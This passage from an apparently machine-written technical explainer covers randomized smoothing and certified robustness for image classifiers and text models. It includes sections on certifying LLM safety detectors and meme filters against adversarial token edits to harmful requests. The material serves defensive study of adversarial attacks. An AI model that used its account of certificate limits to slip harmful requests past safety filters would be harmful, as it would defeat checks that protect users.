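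This makes Gaussian noise informative even though no camera produces it. A classifier that often fails under Gaussian noise almost certainly has errors very close to ordinary images, and a tester can detect this by counting errors on noisy images, without designing an attack. Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses that other researchers had already broken. None had improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so this test would have revealed that they were weak.

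A good result is weaker evidence, because an unsmoothed classifier can have a tiny pocket of errors right beside a photograph, and random noise would almost never land in it. Lowering the error rate under noise also moves the nearest error away slowly. For a linear classifier at σ = 0.1, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.48.

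Resistance to pixel noise also doesn't carry over to every other kind of change. In Ford and colleagues' tests, training an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise raised its average accuracy on a set of synthetic corruptions from 45.0% to 52.6%. But its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on images with artificial fog, and from 45.2% to 39.0% on images with altered contrast.

### The dispute over small changes

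Most certificates for images cover norm-bounded changes, whose size stays below a limit under a fixed measure such as the length used above. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a common complaint that norm bounds are too weak and too strong a model of real attackers. They are too weak because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, and a vandal can turn a sign or cover part of it. They are too strong because they let the attacker set every pixel at will, which requires complete control of the input.

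Mangal and colleagues reply that a model must at least resist norm-bounded changes to be used safely where security is critical. They also argue that nobody can formalize semantic similarity, the property of two images having the same meaning. If they are right, no precise set of "all harmless changes" could replace the norm-bounded ones.

The first reply answers the charge of weakness fairly well. If an invisible change to an image can make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, we have good reason to distrust the classifier, whatever else it can withstand. But a minimal requirement can only justify rejecting a system, so a certificate that a developer offers as a reason to accept one needs more support.

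The reply is weaker against the objection that the specification is too strong. If nobody can reach the pixels of a camera inside a locked factory, failures on carefully designed pixel changes do its owner no harm. Protecting against those changes also reduces accuracy on unchanged images, which fell from 74.4% to 56.0% on ImageNet when Sun and colleagues raised the noise from 0.5 to 1.0. Mangal and colleagues themselves note that companies deploy vulnerable models and that few have adopted certified defenses.

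Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people infer too much from certificates. A certificate gives a distance within which the answer stays the same, but the answer may be wrong, and the image may already contain an attack. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. This classifier is useless, yet every input gets a certificate with a radius of 0.67σ under Gaussian noise. Published certified accuracies exclude such cases by counting only correct answers, but the correct answers are not known when a system is in use. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by showing where errors cannot be, so only trusted users should see them.

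In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) partly address the problem of images that already contain an attack. They treat the received image as possibly attacked and check whether the original lies within its certified radius. If the attacker can make changes of length at most 0.3 and the received image has a certified radius of 0.5, the original must lie inside that radius and get the same answer, so the attack has not changed the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant under a known limit on the attacker. The disagreement is over whether anyone knows such a limit, and for most applications nobody has shown one.

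*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on a rival method that certifies without sampling, also argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that smoothing needs thousands of runs per image. The first objection seems overstated. If the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same label at σ = 0.25, reducing the chance of a false certificate from one in 1,000 to one in a million shrinks the certified radius only from 0.95 to 0.91.

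The amount of computation is a more serious problem. Zargarbashi and colleagues needed 2,000 runs per image to certify 56% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of just 0.14. Their faster check takes 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label, but it approves fewer images (56% against 70%). It limits wrong approvals to 5% averaged over future images. In the terms used earlier, this is an average-case guarantee rather than one for each starting input, so the limit may not hold for a particular image or class.

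### Noise on brightness, blur and rotation

Some changes that preserve an image's meaning are easy to describe, even if nobody can formalize meaning in general. Rotating a photograph by ten degrees alters almost every pixel, but a single number, the angle, describes the change. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) applies noise to such numbers instead of to pixels. Its smoothed classifier brightens, blurs or shifts the image by random amounts and returns the most common answer.

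Brightness is the simplest case. Adding $a$ to every channel value and then $b$ is the same as adding $a+b$ once, so the half-space argument works in one dimension. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the brightness and $p$ = 0.99, the answer stays the same under any brightness shift of up to 0.2 × 2.33 ≈ 0.47, or 47% of the full range. The pixel certificate in the earlier example could not cover a shift of even one grey level.

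Blur also adds up in this way if we measure it by the square of its width. Since blur is never negative, Li and colleagues considered noise that takes only positive values. They chose an exponential distribution because it let them certify a larger range than a Gaussian one, not because it describes how real lenses blur.

Rotation is harder because a computer has to interpolate between pixels when it turns an image, so two turns of 15 degrees don't produce quite the same picture as one turn of 30. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and compute a Gaussian pixel certificate at each. They then prove that the image at every angle in between lies within the certified radius of one of these images. This builds a guarantee about a realistic change from pixel certificates, which supports Mangal and colleagues' claim that norm-bounded robustness is a foundation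 for other kinds of robustness.

The next table gives their ImageNet results. For comparison, the last column shows an ordinary classifier's accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried within the same limits.

| Permitted change | Certified accuracy | Ordinary classifier under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, squared width up to 36 | 51.6% | 8.2% |
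| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and blur, the certified models are clearly better. For rotation and scaling, the ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack was higher than the certified accuracy. The certified models also exceeded their certified accuracy, but they reached only 36.4% under the scaling attacks. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is a weak attack, and that their certified models lose accuracy on unchanged images.

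These certificates cover only the listed transformations. A certificate for rotating a flat photograph, for example, doesn't cover viewing the object from another position. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) addresses changes of viewpoint in radar images by generating views of the same scene from other positions and combining the classifier's answers. Under a range of attacks, this gave higher accuracy than randomized smoothing with the same number of classifier runs, though generating the views took more computation. Accuracy under known attacks is weaker evidence than a certificate, since a better attack may still succeed.

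### Noise that favors some directions

Another option is to keep the noise on the pixels but make it larger in some directions than in others. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give each channel value its own scale. One of their patterns puts less noise in the center of the image, where the object usually is, and more at the edges. If $\sigma_i$ is the scale for value $i$ relative to a base noise level and $R$ is the ordinary radius at that level, the certificate covers every change with

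$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2} < R.$$

These changes fill an ellipsoid instead of a ball, so the guarantee for an arbitrary direction depends on the ellipsoid's narrowest width. For an image with only two values, with scales of 0.1 and 10, the geometric mean of the scales is 1, so the ellipsoid has the same average width as a ball of radius $R$. But the certificate covers changes to the first value only up to 0.1$R$. Hong and colleagues report both the average and the narrowest width, and say that the average is not a formal guarantee. Readers need to check which of the two a reported improvement refers to.

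In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) use data to choose the directions of the noise. For each image, they find the 500 most similar training images, calculate how these vary, and shape the noise to match. They argue that similar images show which changes actually happen, while equal noise in all directions mostly covers changes that never do. Their noise comes closer than plain Gaussian noise to preserving the structure of real photographs.

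On a task of recognizing smiles in photographs of faces, noise scaled to the variation among similar images had a reported certified accuracy of 92% at σ = 0.5, against 45% for ordinary Gaussian noise. This comparison overstates the method's advantage for two reasons. Its σ multiplies the variation among similar images, while the ordinary σ multiplies the full pixel range, so equal values of σ don't mean equal amounts of noise. The classifiers also weren't retrained on noisy images, although ordinary smoothing relies on such training or on a denoiser. The 45% is about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

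The shaped noise also varies in only 500 directions, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who alters a few pixels in some other direction. The method selects similar images by pixel distance and ignores their labels, so the images closest to a smiling face may include faces that aren't smiling. The noise could then move the picture toward one with a different correct answer. Human judges could check how often this happens.

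Both methods also have the problem that Sun and colleagues solved for a single σ. Niazi and colleagues choose the noise for the original image and hold it fixed in the proof while the image changes, as do Hong and colleagues in the version that fits noise to each image. But a deployed system receives only the changed image and would choose its noise from that. Unless someone proves that the choice stays the same for nearby images, the certificate may describe a different classifier from the one the system runs.

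### Discarding unrealistic images

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that adding ordinary Gaussian noise and discarding the results that don't look like valid images can invalidate the certificate. Suppose a filter rejects nine out of ten noisy images, and 90% of the rest get the answer "stop sign". Entering $p$ = 0.9 in the formula is a mistake, because only 9% of all noisy images both passed the filter and got that answer. The half-space argument applies to the 9% and not the 90%, since an attack can also change how many images pass.

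They give an example with a single number in place of an image. The noise has standard deviation 1, and the filter keeps only results below −1, which get label 0, or above 1, which get label 1. Starting from −0.1, label 0 wins 57.6% of the results that pass, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, though, the winner changes at zero, only 0.1 away. The correct calculation uses each label's share of all results, 18.4% and 13.6%:

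$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(0.184) - \Phi^{-1}(0.136)\right] \approx 0.1.$$

The usual formula remains valid if the accepted images form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two accepted images is also accepted. A filter that requires all channel values to lie between 0 and 1 meets this condition. A filter for realistic photographs generally doesn't, because a blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure. Moving out-of-range values to the nearest limit also keeps the formula valid, because it discards no images.

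Filtering noisy images can make the usual formula greatly overstate how many images are certified. Khilji and colleagues tested a published CIFAR-10 classifier with a filter that keeps only noisy images on which the classifier is more than 90% confident. At a radius of 0.5, the usual formula reported 60.07% of images as certified, while the correct calculation gave 32.02%. Smoothing without a filter gave 39.17%. In a separate set of 128 images, they confirmed 12 cases in which the answer changed inside the supposedly safe radius. When they compared nine thresholds for the filter, not filtering worked best.

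### Testing the classifier without smoothing

A smoothed guarantee about an ordinary classifier requires only independent draws and a count of failures, not these theorems. The tester could therefore draw brightness changes from the actual camera's exposure errors, and rotations from the angles at which installers mount it. The tester can also filter the images, because those that pass are independent draws from the filtered distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to their failure rate. The guarantee then covers only images that pass the filter, and the tester should publish the share that do. Filtering by the classifier's own confidence would defeat the purpose, since it could remove the images that cause failures.

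The perturbation model also has to include any processing between adding the noise and classifying the image. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on Gaussian noise against the heaviest noise in a standard benchmark. It classified 57% of the images correctly when they added the noise in memory. On the benchmark's published files, which had also gone through JPEG compression, it classified only 10% correctly, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

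## Choosing token-level noise for text

One cannot add Gaussian noise directly to a sentence. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a numerical ID. Adding 0.3 to token ID 4,512 gives a number that matches no token, and adding 1 may give the ID of an unrelated word. Computer files have the same problem. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of adding −0.09 to one byte and 0.07 to the next, after which the result is no longer a sequence of bytes because bytes are whole numbers.

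Gaussian noise can be added to a model's token embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, but users and attackers choose tokens rather than embeddings. The embeddings of real tokens are isolated points, so a certified radius shorter than the gap to the nearest one covers no other choice of words. A longer radius covers some word swaps, but which ones depends on where training placed the embeddings. Inserting a word at the start also shifts every later embedding by one position, which can put two nearly identical texts far apart in embedding space. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that certificates in embedding space typically fail to cover even a small number of edits to the text.

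### Four kinds of noise

The alternative is to change the tokens or characters themselves. The table shows four ways to do this at scale β, with one possible result for the sentence "This tablet is not safe for children".

| Noise | What happens with probability β | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | A blank replaces the token | This ___ is not safe ___ children |
| Uniform replacement | A random other token replaces it | This tablet is not safe violin children |
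| Deletion | The token disappears | This tablet is safe for children |
| Character edits | A character changes, disappears or gains a neighbor | This tablet is not sage for children |

Certificates for these kinds of noise count changes instead of measuring a length. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. The edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Either can count words, tokens or characters, so a radius of three is hard to interpret without knowing the unit. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) counts characters.

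### The masking certificate

Suppose an attacker changes $r$ tokens of a text $x$ to get $x'$, and the noise masks each token with probability $\beta$. If we apply the same random mask to both texts, it hides all the changed positions with probability $\beta^r$. The two masked texts are then identical, so the model gives them the same answer.

In the remaining cases, at least one changed token is visible. The proof assumes the worst about these, namely that the model always answers correctly on the original and never on the changed text. If $p(x)$ is the smoothed score, the share of masked copies that get the correct answer, then

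$$p(x') \ge p(x) - (1-\beta^r).$$

With a score of 0.99 and a majority vote, the answer stays the same as long as $\beta^r$ exceeds 0.51. At β = 0.9 this allows six changed tokens, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. At β = 0.5 it allows none, because one changed token lowers the guaranteed score to 0.49.

| β | Certified radius at score 0.99 | Average words left of 40 |
|---|---|---|
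| 0.5 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 2 |

A large radius thus requires a model that can answer correctly from a tenth of the words or fewer, which is often impossible for short texts. At β = 0.9, a 20-word text loses every word in 12% of the copies, so the model can't reach a score of 0.99 unless it also gives the correct answer when every word is blank.

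Whether a model can still classify a text with so many words masked depends on the task. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, trained classifiers on texts with a fixed share of words masked. With 90% masked, a classifier still identified the topic of 91.1% of news articles, and more than half of the articles had a certified radius of at least five words. In sentiment classification of short texts, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words masked to 49.6% with 90% masked, which is about chance. A news article contains many clues to its topic, but the sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word such as "love".

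Those radii are somewhat less secure than the formula above. Zeng and colleagues multiply the possible fall in the score by the probability that the model is right when at least one changed word is visible, using the overall score as an estimate of that probability. If the attacker changes the one word that decides the answer, the model is right more often than average when that word is visible, so the true fall can be larger than the estimate.

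*RobustMask* (2025) applies masking outside ordinary classification, to models that rank search results. The method aims to limit how much a few altered words in a document can change its position.

### Insertions and deletions

The masking proof compares texts position by position, so it covers only substitutions. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word voids such a certificate, so they use deletion noise instead. If one text has an extra word, random deletions can still turn both texts into the same shorter text, and their proof relies on this overlap.

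Their certified radius is the largest whole number $r$ for which

$$\beta^r \ge 1 - \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2},$$

where $p_1$ is a lower limit on the score of the top answer and $p_2$ an upper limit on the score of the runner-up. For scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the right side is 0.51, so β = 0.9 again gives a radius of six. The radius now covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, although the noise only deletes. As *RS-Del* explains, this is enough because the noise only has to produce similar distributions from texts that are a few edits apart.

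In *CERT-ED*, the noise deleted 80% to 95% of the words. The median certified radius was two words for news topics and film reviews, six for spam, and eight for a collection of unreliable news articles averaging 385 words. Accuracy fell most on film reviews, from 93.5% to 88.3%. *CERT-ED* suggests that a single "not" is more likely to matter in a review.

Long texts can usually tolerate more deletion than short ones, so *AdaptDel* sets the deletion rate by length. An inserted word changes the length and therefore the rate, just as a small attack can change σ when a system picks it for each image. The new proof accounts for this. The paper reports that the median number of texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to about four more words of radius, based on the *CERT-ED* results, where each extra word multiplied the number of covered texts by roughly ten million.

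### Certification as a knapsack problem

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculate the exact worst case for several kinds of noise by treating it as a knapsack problem, the problem of filling a bag of fixed capacity from a list of items. Each possible noisy text $z$ is an item. Its weight is the probability that the noise turns the original text $x$ into $z$, and its value is the probability that the noise turns the changed text $x'$ into $z$.

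The tester knows only that the items with correct answers have a total weight of $p$. The worst model consistent with this gives correct answers on the items that add the least value. The tester finds these items by taking them in increasing order of value divided by weight until their total weight reaches $p$, using a fraction of the last item if necessary. Their total value is the lowest score that $x'$ can have. With Gaussian noise, the same procedure produces the half-space used in the image certificate.

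With masking, there are only two kinds of item. Noisy texts that show a changed position can't come from $x'$, so they have no value, and their total weight is $1-\beta^r$. Noisy texts that hide every changed position are equally likely from $x$ and $x'$. Filling the bag with the zero-value items first leaves $p-(1-\beta^r)$, which is the simple bound again. No proof that uses only the score can give a better bound for masking.

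Uniform replacement gives slightly stronger guarantees than masking because it can turn any token into any other, so every noisy text can come from both $x$ and $x'$. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same score and any practical β, its radius is never smaller than the masking radius. But the advantage vanishes as the vocabulary grows. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, β = 0.25, a score of 0.99 and one changed token, the guaranteed score is 0.240005 for uniform replacement and 0.24 for masking.

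The experiment used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, with a million noisy copies of each request and β = 0.1. A language model restored each noisy copy to readable text, and another, acting as a safety detector, classified the result as safe or unsafe.

| Detector | Average radius, masking | Average radius, uniform replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
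| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The best result with uniform replacement is thus an average of 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the request. These certificates don't cover insertions or deletions.

In a more restricted setting, the researchers kept the first ten tokens of the request fixed, added padding at the end, and applied noise at β = 0.25 to everything after the fixed tokens. The Llama-3-8B detector then had an average radius of 6.41 with uniform replacement and 6.57 with masking. The radius counts substitutions within the noisy region, not the length of text that someone could append. The detector always receives the first ten tokens intact, and these may contain much of the request.

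Raising β to 1 here makes the radius infinite, because the detector's output then depends only on the first ten tokens. Chen and colleagues warn that an infinite radius can mislead, since a short addition can change what the request means.

### What the decision threshold implies

All these radii depend on an unusually low threshold. Under a majority vote, masking at β = 0.25 can't certify even one changed token, however good the detector is. Chen and colleagues therefore count a request as harmful if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 21,700.

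They chose this figure by testing harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot questions. If the detector flags none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability that it flags such a copy is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence.

The 0.0046% limit applies to the noisy copies of a single prompt, not to the share of harmless prompts that the system flags. If the detector flags one in 10,000 copies (0.01%) of a harmless question about chemistry, the smoothed detector classifies that question as harmful. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts to set the threshold and to check it, and they state that the result doesn't establish a false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in general, which remains unknown.

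The threshold is also expensive to apply. A single flag among 100,000 noisy copies raises the upper limit to about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high to clear the prompt. If a company saves money by running the detector on one noisy copy per request, the certificate guarantees only a 0.0046% chance that the detector flags a changed harmful request.

Raising the threshold shrinks the radius quickly. The next table gives averages over three detectors at β = 0.1.

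| Share of copies needed to flag a request | Masking | Uniform replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.1% | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

On average, these detectors flagged about 95% of the noisy copies of each unchanged harmful request. Even that rate supports almost no guarantee against deliberately chosen edits unless the system treats a request as harmful when only a tiny share of its noisy copies are flagged.

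### Edit distance and meaning

Token edits are a weak model of language because the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. For example, adding the single word "not" to "This tablet is safe for children" reverses its meaning.

| Changed sentence | Edit distance in words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| This tablet is safe for chidren | 1 | Same |
| This tablet is not safe for children | 1 | Reversed |
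| Children can take these pills without risk | 7 | Nearly the same |

A certificate with a radius of one word requires the same answer for the first two changed sentences. That is what we want if the classifier's task is to recognize medical texts, but if its task is to decide whether the sentence declares the tablet safe, the certificate proves that it gets the second sentence wrong.

A larger radius wouldn't help with the paraphrase. The certificate would need a radius of seven to reach it, but six substitutions can turn this sentence into any other six-word sentence, so a classifier certified at radius seven would have to give every six-word sentence the same answer.

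Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about harmful requests. They define $K$ as the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed to make a request harmless. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, $K$ is 2. A detector that judges meaning correctly can't have a radius of $K$ or more, because some change to $K$ tokens makes the request harmless. By their own annotation, this limits the average radius on AdvBench to 2.12, so 2.02 is close to the maximum for a correct detector. They didn't collect annotations from independent readers.

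When GPT-4o restored the masked text, the average radius rose to 2.76, above the limit. According to the paper, GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after the critical words have changed. A larger radius may therefore mean that the detector is flagging requests that are no longer harmful.

The noise can also remove the meaning. With $K$ = 2 critical tokens, masking hides both in 1% of the copies at β = 0.1 and in about 6% at β = 0.25. "Safe" may well be the right answer for those copies, but it counts as an error in the smoothed score. Deletion is worse in this respect, because it leaves no blank to show that something is missing. At β = 0.1, about 5% of the copies of "This tablet is not safe for children" lose only the word "not", which leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. A smoothed guarantee based on token noise therefore needs a judge to check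 whether the correct answer has changed.

### When edit noise is a fair model

The most obvious use for character noise is to model typing errors. People tend to hit neighboring keys and swap letters, so a tester should draw errors from records of real typing where possible, rather than choose characters at random. The error rate should come from the same records. If typists get one character in 100 wrong, most of the words in a message are still correct. A text with 90% of its words missing doesn't resemble anything a user would send, so masking that many words is useful only for the proof.

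Transcription errors are another fair case, and they show why the source of the noise matters. Suppose a customer says "I can't come on Friday" and dictation software writes "can". The customer's meaning hasn't changed, so a booking system that confirms Friday has failed. If the customer types "I can come on Friday", confirming Friday is correct. The system receives the same words in both cases, so the judge needs to be told whether the noise represents a transcription error or a change in what the customer meant. Transcription noise should also swap words that sound alike, which uniform replacement doesn't do.

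Token edits can also model tampering if something limits how much an attacker can change. *RS-Del* considers malicious programs altered to escape detection. The attacker has to keep the program working, and edit distance roughly tracks the number of rounds of alteration, so it is a reasonable proxy for the attacker's effort. The smoothed detector reached a certified accuracy of 91% against edits to 128 bytes. By the paper's formula, a majority vote can certify robustness to that many edits only if the noise deletes more than 99.4% of the file. Unlike a short message, program files evidently contain enough repeated evidence for detection to work after that much deletion.

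Edit noise is a poor model when people are free to reword a request, translate it or add a paragraph of background. These changes alter most of the tokens and are far from random. Chen and colleagues list long prompts that read like ordinary language among the cases their certificates don't cover. A tester who expects such changes needs noise that modifies whole sentences, for example a distribution over paraphrases.

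### Text combined with images or numbers

Some systems receive text and images together, and a tester might certify each part separately. Each certificate then holds only while the other part stays the same, so neither covers small changes to the image combined with a few edits to the text. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that combining separate certificates is invalid in general, even if the noise on the two parts is independent.

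Their hybrid method adds discrete noise to the text and Gaussian noise to the image at the same time, then finds the worst case for both changes together. With masking, the calculation is short. If the mask hides all $r$ changed tokens, only the image change matters, and the Gaussian formula applies to those copies. The guaranteed score after an image change of length $\varepsilon$ is

$$\beta^r\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p-1+\beta^r}{\beta^r}\right)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

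provided that $p$ exceeds $1-\beta^r$. For a score of 0.99, β = 0.9 and a majority vote, this gives the following limits.

| Changed tokens | Certified image radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33σ |
| 3 | 1.72σ |
| 6 | 0.52σ |
| 7 | None |

If six tokens change, the joint calculation allows less than a quarter of the 2.33σ image change that one would infer from separate certificates.

Delattre and colleagues tested their method with uniform replacement on memes whose text and image a safety filter classified as harmless separately but unsafe together. When only appended text could change, the hybrid certificate had an average image radius of 3.76 with one changed token, compared with 3.99 for image noise alone. Its average text radius was 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for text noise alone. When any token could change, the average text radius fell to 0.33, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone.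 The researchers explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe.

These figures also depend on the threshold of 0.0046%, which Delattre and colleagues took from Chen and colleagues. The threshold greatly affects the image radius. For Gaussian noise alone, a detector that flags half of the noisy copies gets a radius of zero under a majority vote but 3.91σ under this threshold. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using text prompts and different detectors, so it is weak evidence of how often this filter would flag harmless memes.

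The method also works for tables that mix numbers and categories. A classifier that predicted income from census records kept a certified accuracy of more than 30% for numerical changes of length 1.9, measured in standard deviations, if no category changed. When two categories changed, its certified accuracy was zero for numerical changes longer than 0.75.

For an unsmoothed system, a tester can sample both kinds of change together and count the failures, but should treat numbers in text as quantities. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" adds only one character but increases the dose tenfold. If the noise represents an imprecise scale, the dose should vary by the scale's measured error. If it represents a typing mistake, the test should include the extra zero, and the correct response may be to ask whether the dose is right.

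## Choosing paraphrase noise for text

A language model asked to paraphrase "This tablet is safe for children" can produce "Children can take these pills without risk" in one step, while random token edits would almost never do so. But there is no formula for the probability of each paraphrase and no agreed distance between wordings, so a tester can't compute a certified radius. A smoothed guarantee is still possible, because it needs only independently sampled paraphrases and a way to recognize failures.

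### What defines the distribution

Usually, a language model (the generator) writes the paraphrases and a judge discards those that change the meaning. Let $G(x' \mid x)$ be the probability that the generator rewrites $x$ as $x'$, and $a(x, x')$ the probability that the judge accepts the result. The perturbation model is then

$$K(x' \mid x) = \frac{G(x' \mid x)\, a(x, x')}{\sum_y G(y \mid x)\, a(x, y)}.$$

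We can't write out this sum over all possible texts, but we can easily sample from $K$ by generating rewrites and keeping those the judge accepts. Anything that affects $G$ or $a$ is part of the specification, including the generator's version, prompt and sampling temperature, and the judge's prompt and acceptance cutoff.

The temperature controls how strongly a language model favors its most likely words. At temperature $T$, the model raises each word's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three paraphrases differ in a single word and have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% at $T = 1$, and the system under test fails only on the third. At $T = 0.5$, the probabilities become 88.3%, 11.3% and 0.45%. The failure rate drops from 5% to 0.45% without any change to the system, enough to pass a 1% limit. At a temperature of zero, the generator always picks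 the most likely word, so 1,000 trials test the same sentence 1,000 times, and the Clopper–Pearson bound, though still correct, applies only to that sentence.

The prompt matters in the same way, because "rewrite this formally" and "rewrite this as a hurried teenager would" produce different sentences. The temperature and the prompt replace the scale, although neither measures how far a paraphrase is from the original.

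### From a fixed meaning to a bound

Suppose a user asks a pharmacy chatbot, "Is this tablet safe for my six-year-old?" The leaflet restricts the tablet to people aged 12 and over, so the correct answer is no.

The tester first lists what every rewrite must keep, which here is the tablet, the child's age and the question about safety. Without this list, the judge has to guess and might accept "Is this tablet safe for children?", which drops the age and changes the correct answer to "only from age 12". Rewrites can vary freely in tone here, but they would have to preserve it if the system rated how offensive a message is.

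The generator then produces each rewrite in a separate run. If the tester asks for 20 versions at once, they depend on one another, because the model avoids repeating earlier ones. Removing duplicates afterwards also changes the distribution, since a common wording then counts no more than a rare one. Lumos, a language that Chaudhary and colleagues built for writing specifications, lets a program call an outside tool to rewrite prompts. They require the tool to keep no memory between runs and to behave the same way throughout the test. A company that updates its hosted model halfway through a test would break the second requirement.

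The judge accepts or rejects each rewrite, and the tester records the share accepted. People then read a random sample of the accepted rewrites to estimate how often the correct answer has changed. Once all the settings are fixed, the tester draws a fresh set of rewrites, runs the chatbot once on each, counts the failures and computes the bound.

### How judge errors limit the bound

Suppose 5% of the accepted rewrites change the correct answer. Out of 1,000 rewrites, 950 are valid and 50 are not. The tester doesn't know which are which, and marks every answer other than "no" as a failure.

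The tester marks 50 failures for a chatbot that answers all 1,000 questions correctly, because the correct answer to the 50 changed questions is no longer "no". The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then 6.3%. More trials bring this limit closer to 5% but not below it, so the tester can't certify a failure rate of 1% even for a perfect chatbot.

Subtracting the 5% would be a mistake, because a worse chatbot can get the same score:

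| | Failures on 950 valid rewrites | Marked failures on 50 changed rewrites | Total marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chatbot | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Chatbot that says "no" to every changed question | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The second chatbot fails on 5.3% of the valid rewrites, but the tester marks 50 of its wrong answers as correct. In general, if $m$ is the share of marked failures and $q$ is the share of invalid rewrites, the true failure rate on valid rewrites can be anything from $(m-q)/(1-q)$ (or zero, if that is negative) to $m/(1-q)$. When both are 5%, the range is 0% to 5.3%.

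Reading the 50 marked cases solves this. For the perfect chatbot, reviewers find that all 50 come from invalid rewrites, so the 1,000 trials contain no failure on a valid rewrite. The probability of drawing such a failure is therefore at most 0.30%. Dividing by the valid share of 95% gives a failure rate on valid rewrites of at most 0.31%. But the valid share is also an estimate. If people read 500 accepted rewrites and find 25 invalid ones, the valid share could be as low as 92.7%. Splitting the 5% risk of error equally between the two estimates raises the limit on the failure rate to 0.40%.

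The reviewers should decide whether a paraphrase is valid before they see the chatbot's answer. Otherwise they could excuse a real failure by calling the paraphrase invalid.

As with filtered images, the guarantee covers only the rewrites the judge accepts. If the judge accepts only 60% of valid rewrites, the other 40% go untested, and these may well be the unusual wordings that cause failures.

### A formal definition of preserved meaning

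Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define when a perturbation distribution preserves meaning. Let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has the intended meaning $z$. The distribution may produce only inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and it preserves meaning if every input $x'$ that it can produce satisfies

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_z \left| p(z \mid x') - p(z \mid x) \right| \approx 0.$$

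The left side is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose "Is this tablet safe for children?" refers to a pill with probability 90% and to a tablet computer with probability 10%. "Is this pill safe for children?" can only refer to a pill, so the distance is 0.10. By this definition, a paraphrase that removes an ambiguity may change the meaning, which is useful if the system is supposed to ask what the user meant.

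Nobody can check the definition as it stands. It needs a distance between inputs, and it doesn't specify how close to zero is close enough. It also applies to every input the distribution can produce, and a language model sampled at an ordinary temperature gives nearly any text some small probability. Most importantly, Hiremath and Hiremath note that the intended meanings are unobserved.

A tester can check a weaker version by choosing a tolerance such as 0.1, asking a group of readers what each rewrite in a random sample means, and estimating the share of rewrites that exceed the tolerance. For a smoothed guarantee, the tester only needs to ask whether the correct response is still the same. A pharmacist can judge this for a question about tablets without comparing meanings in general.

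### Paraphrases and guard models

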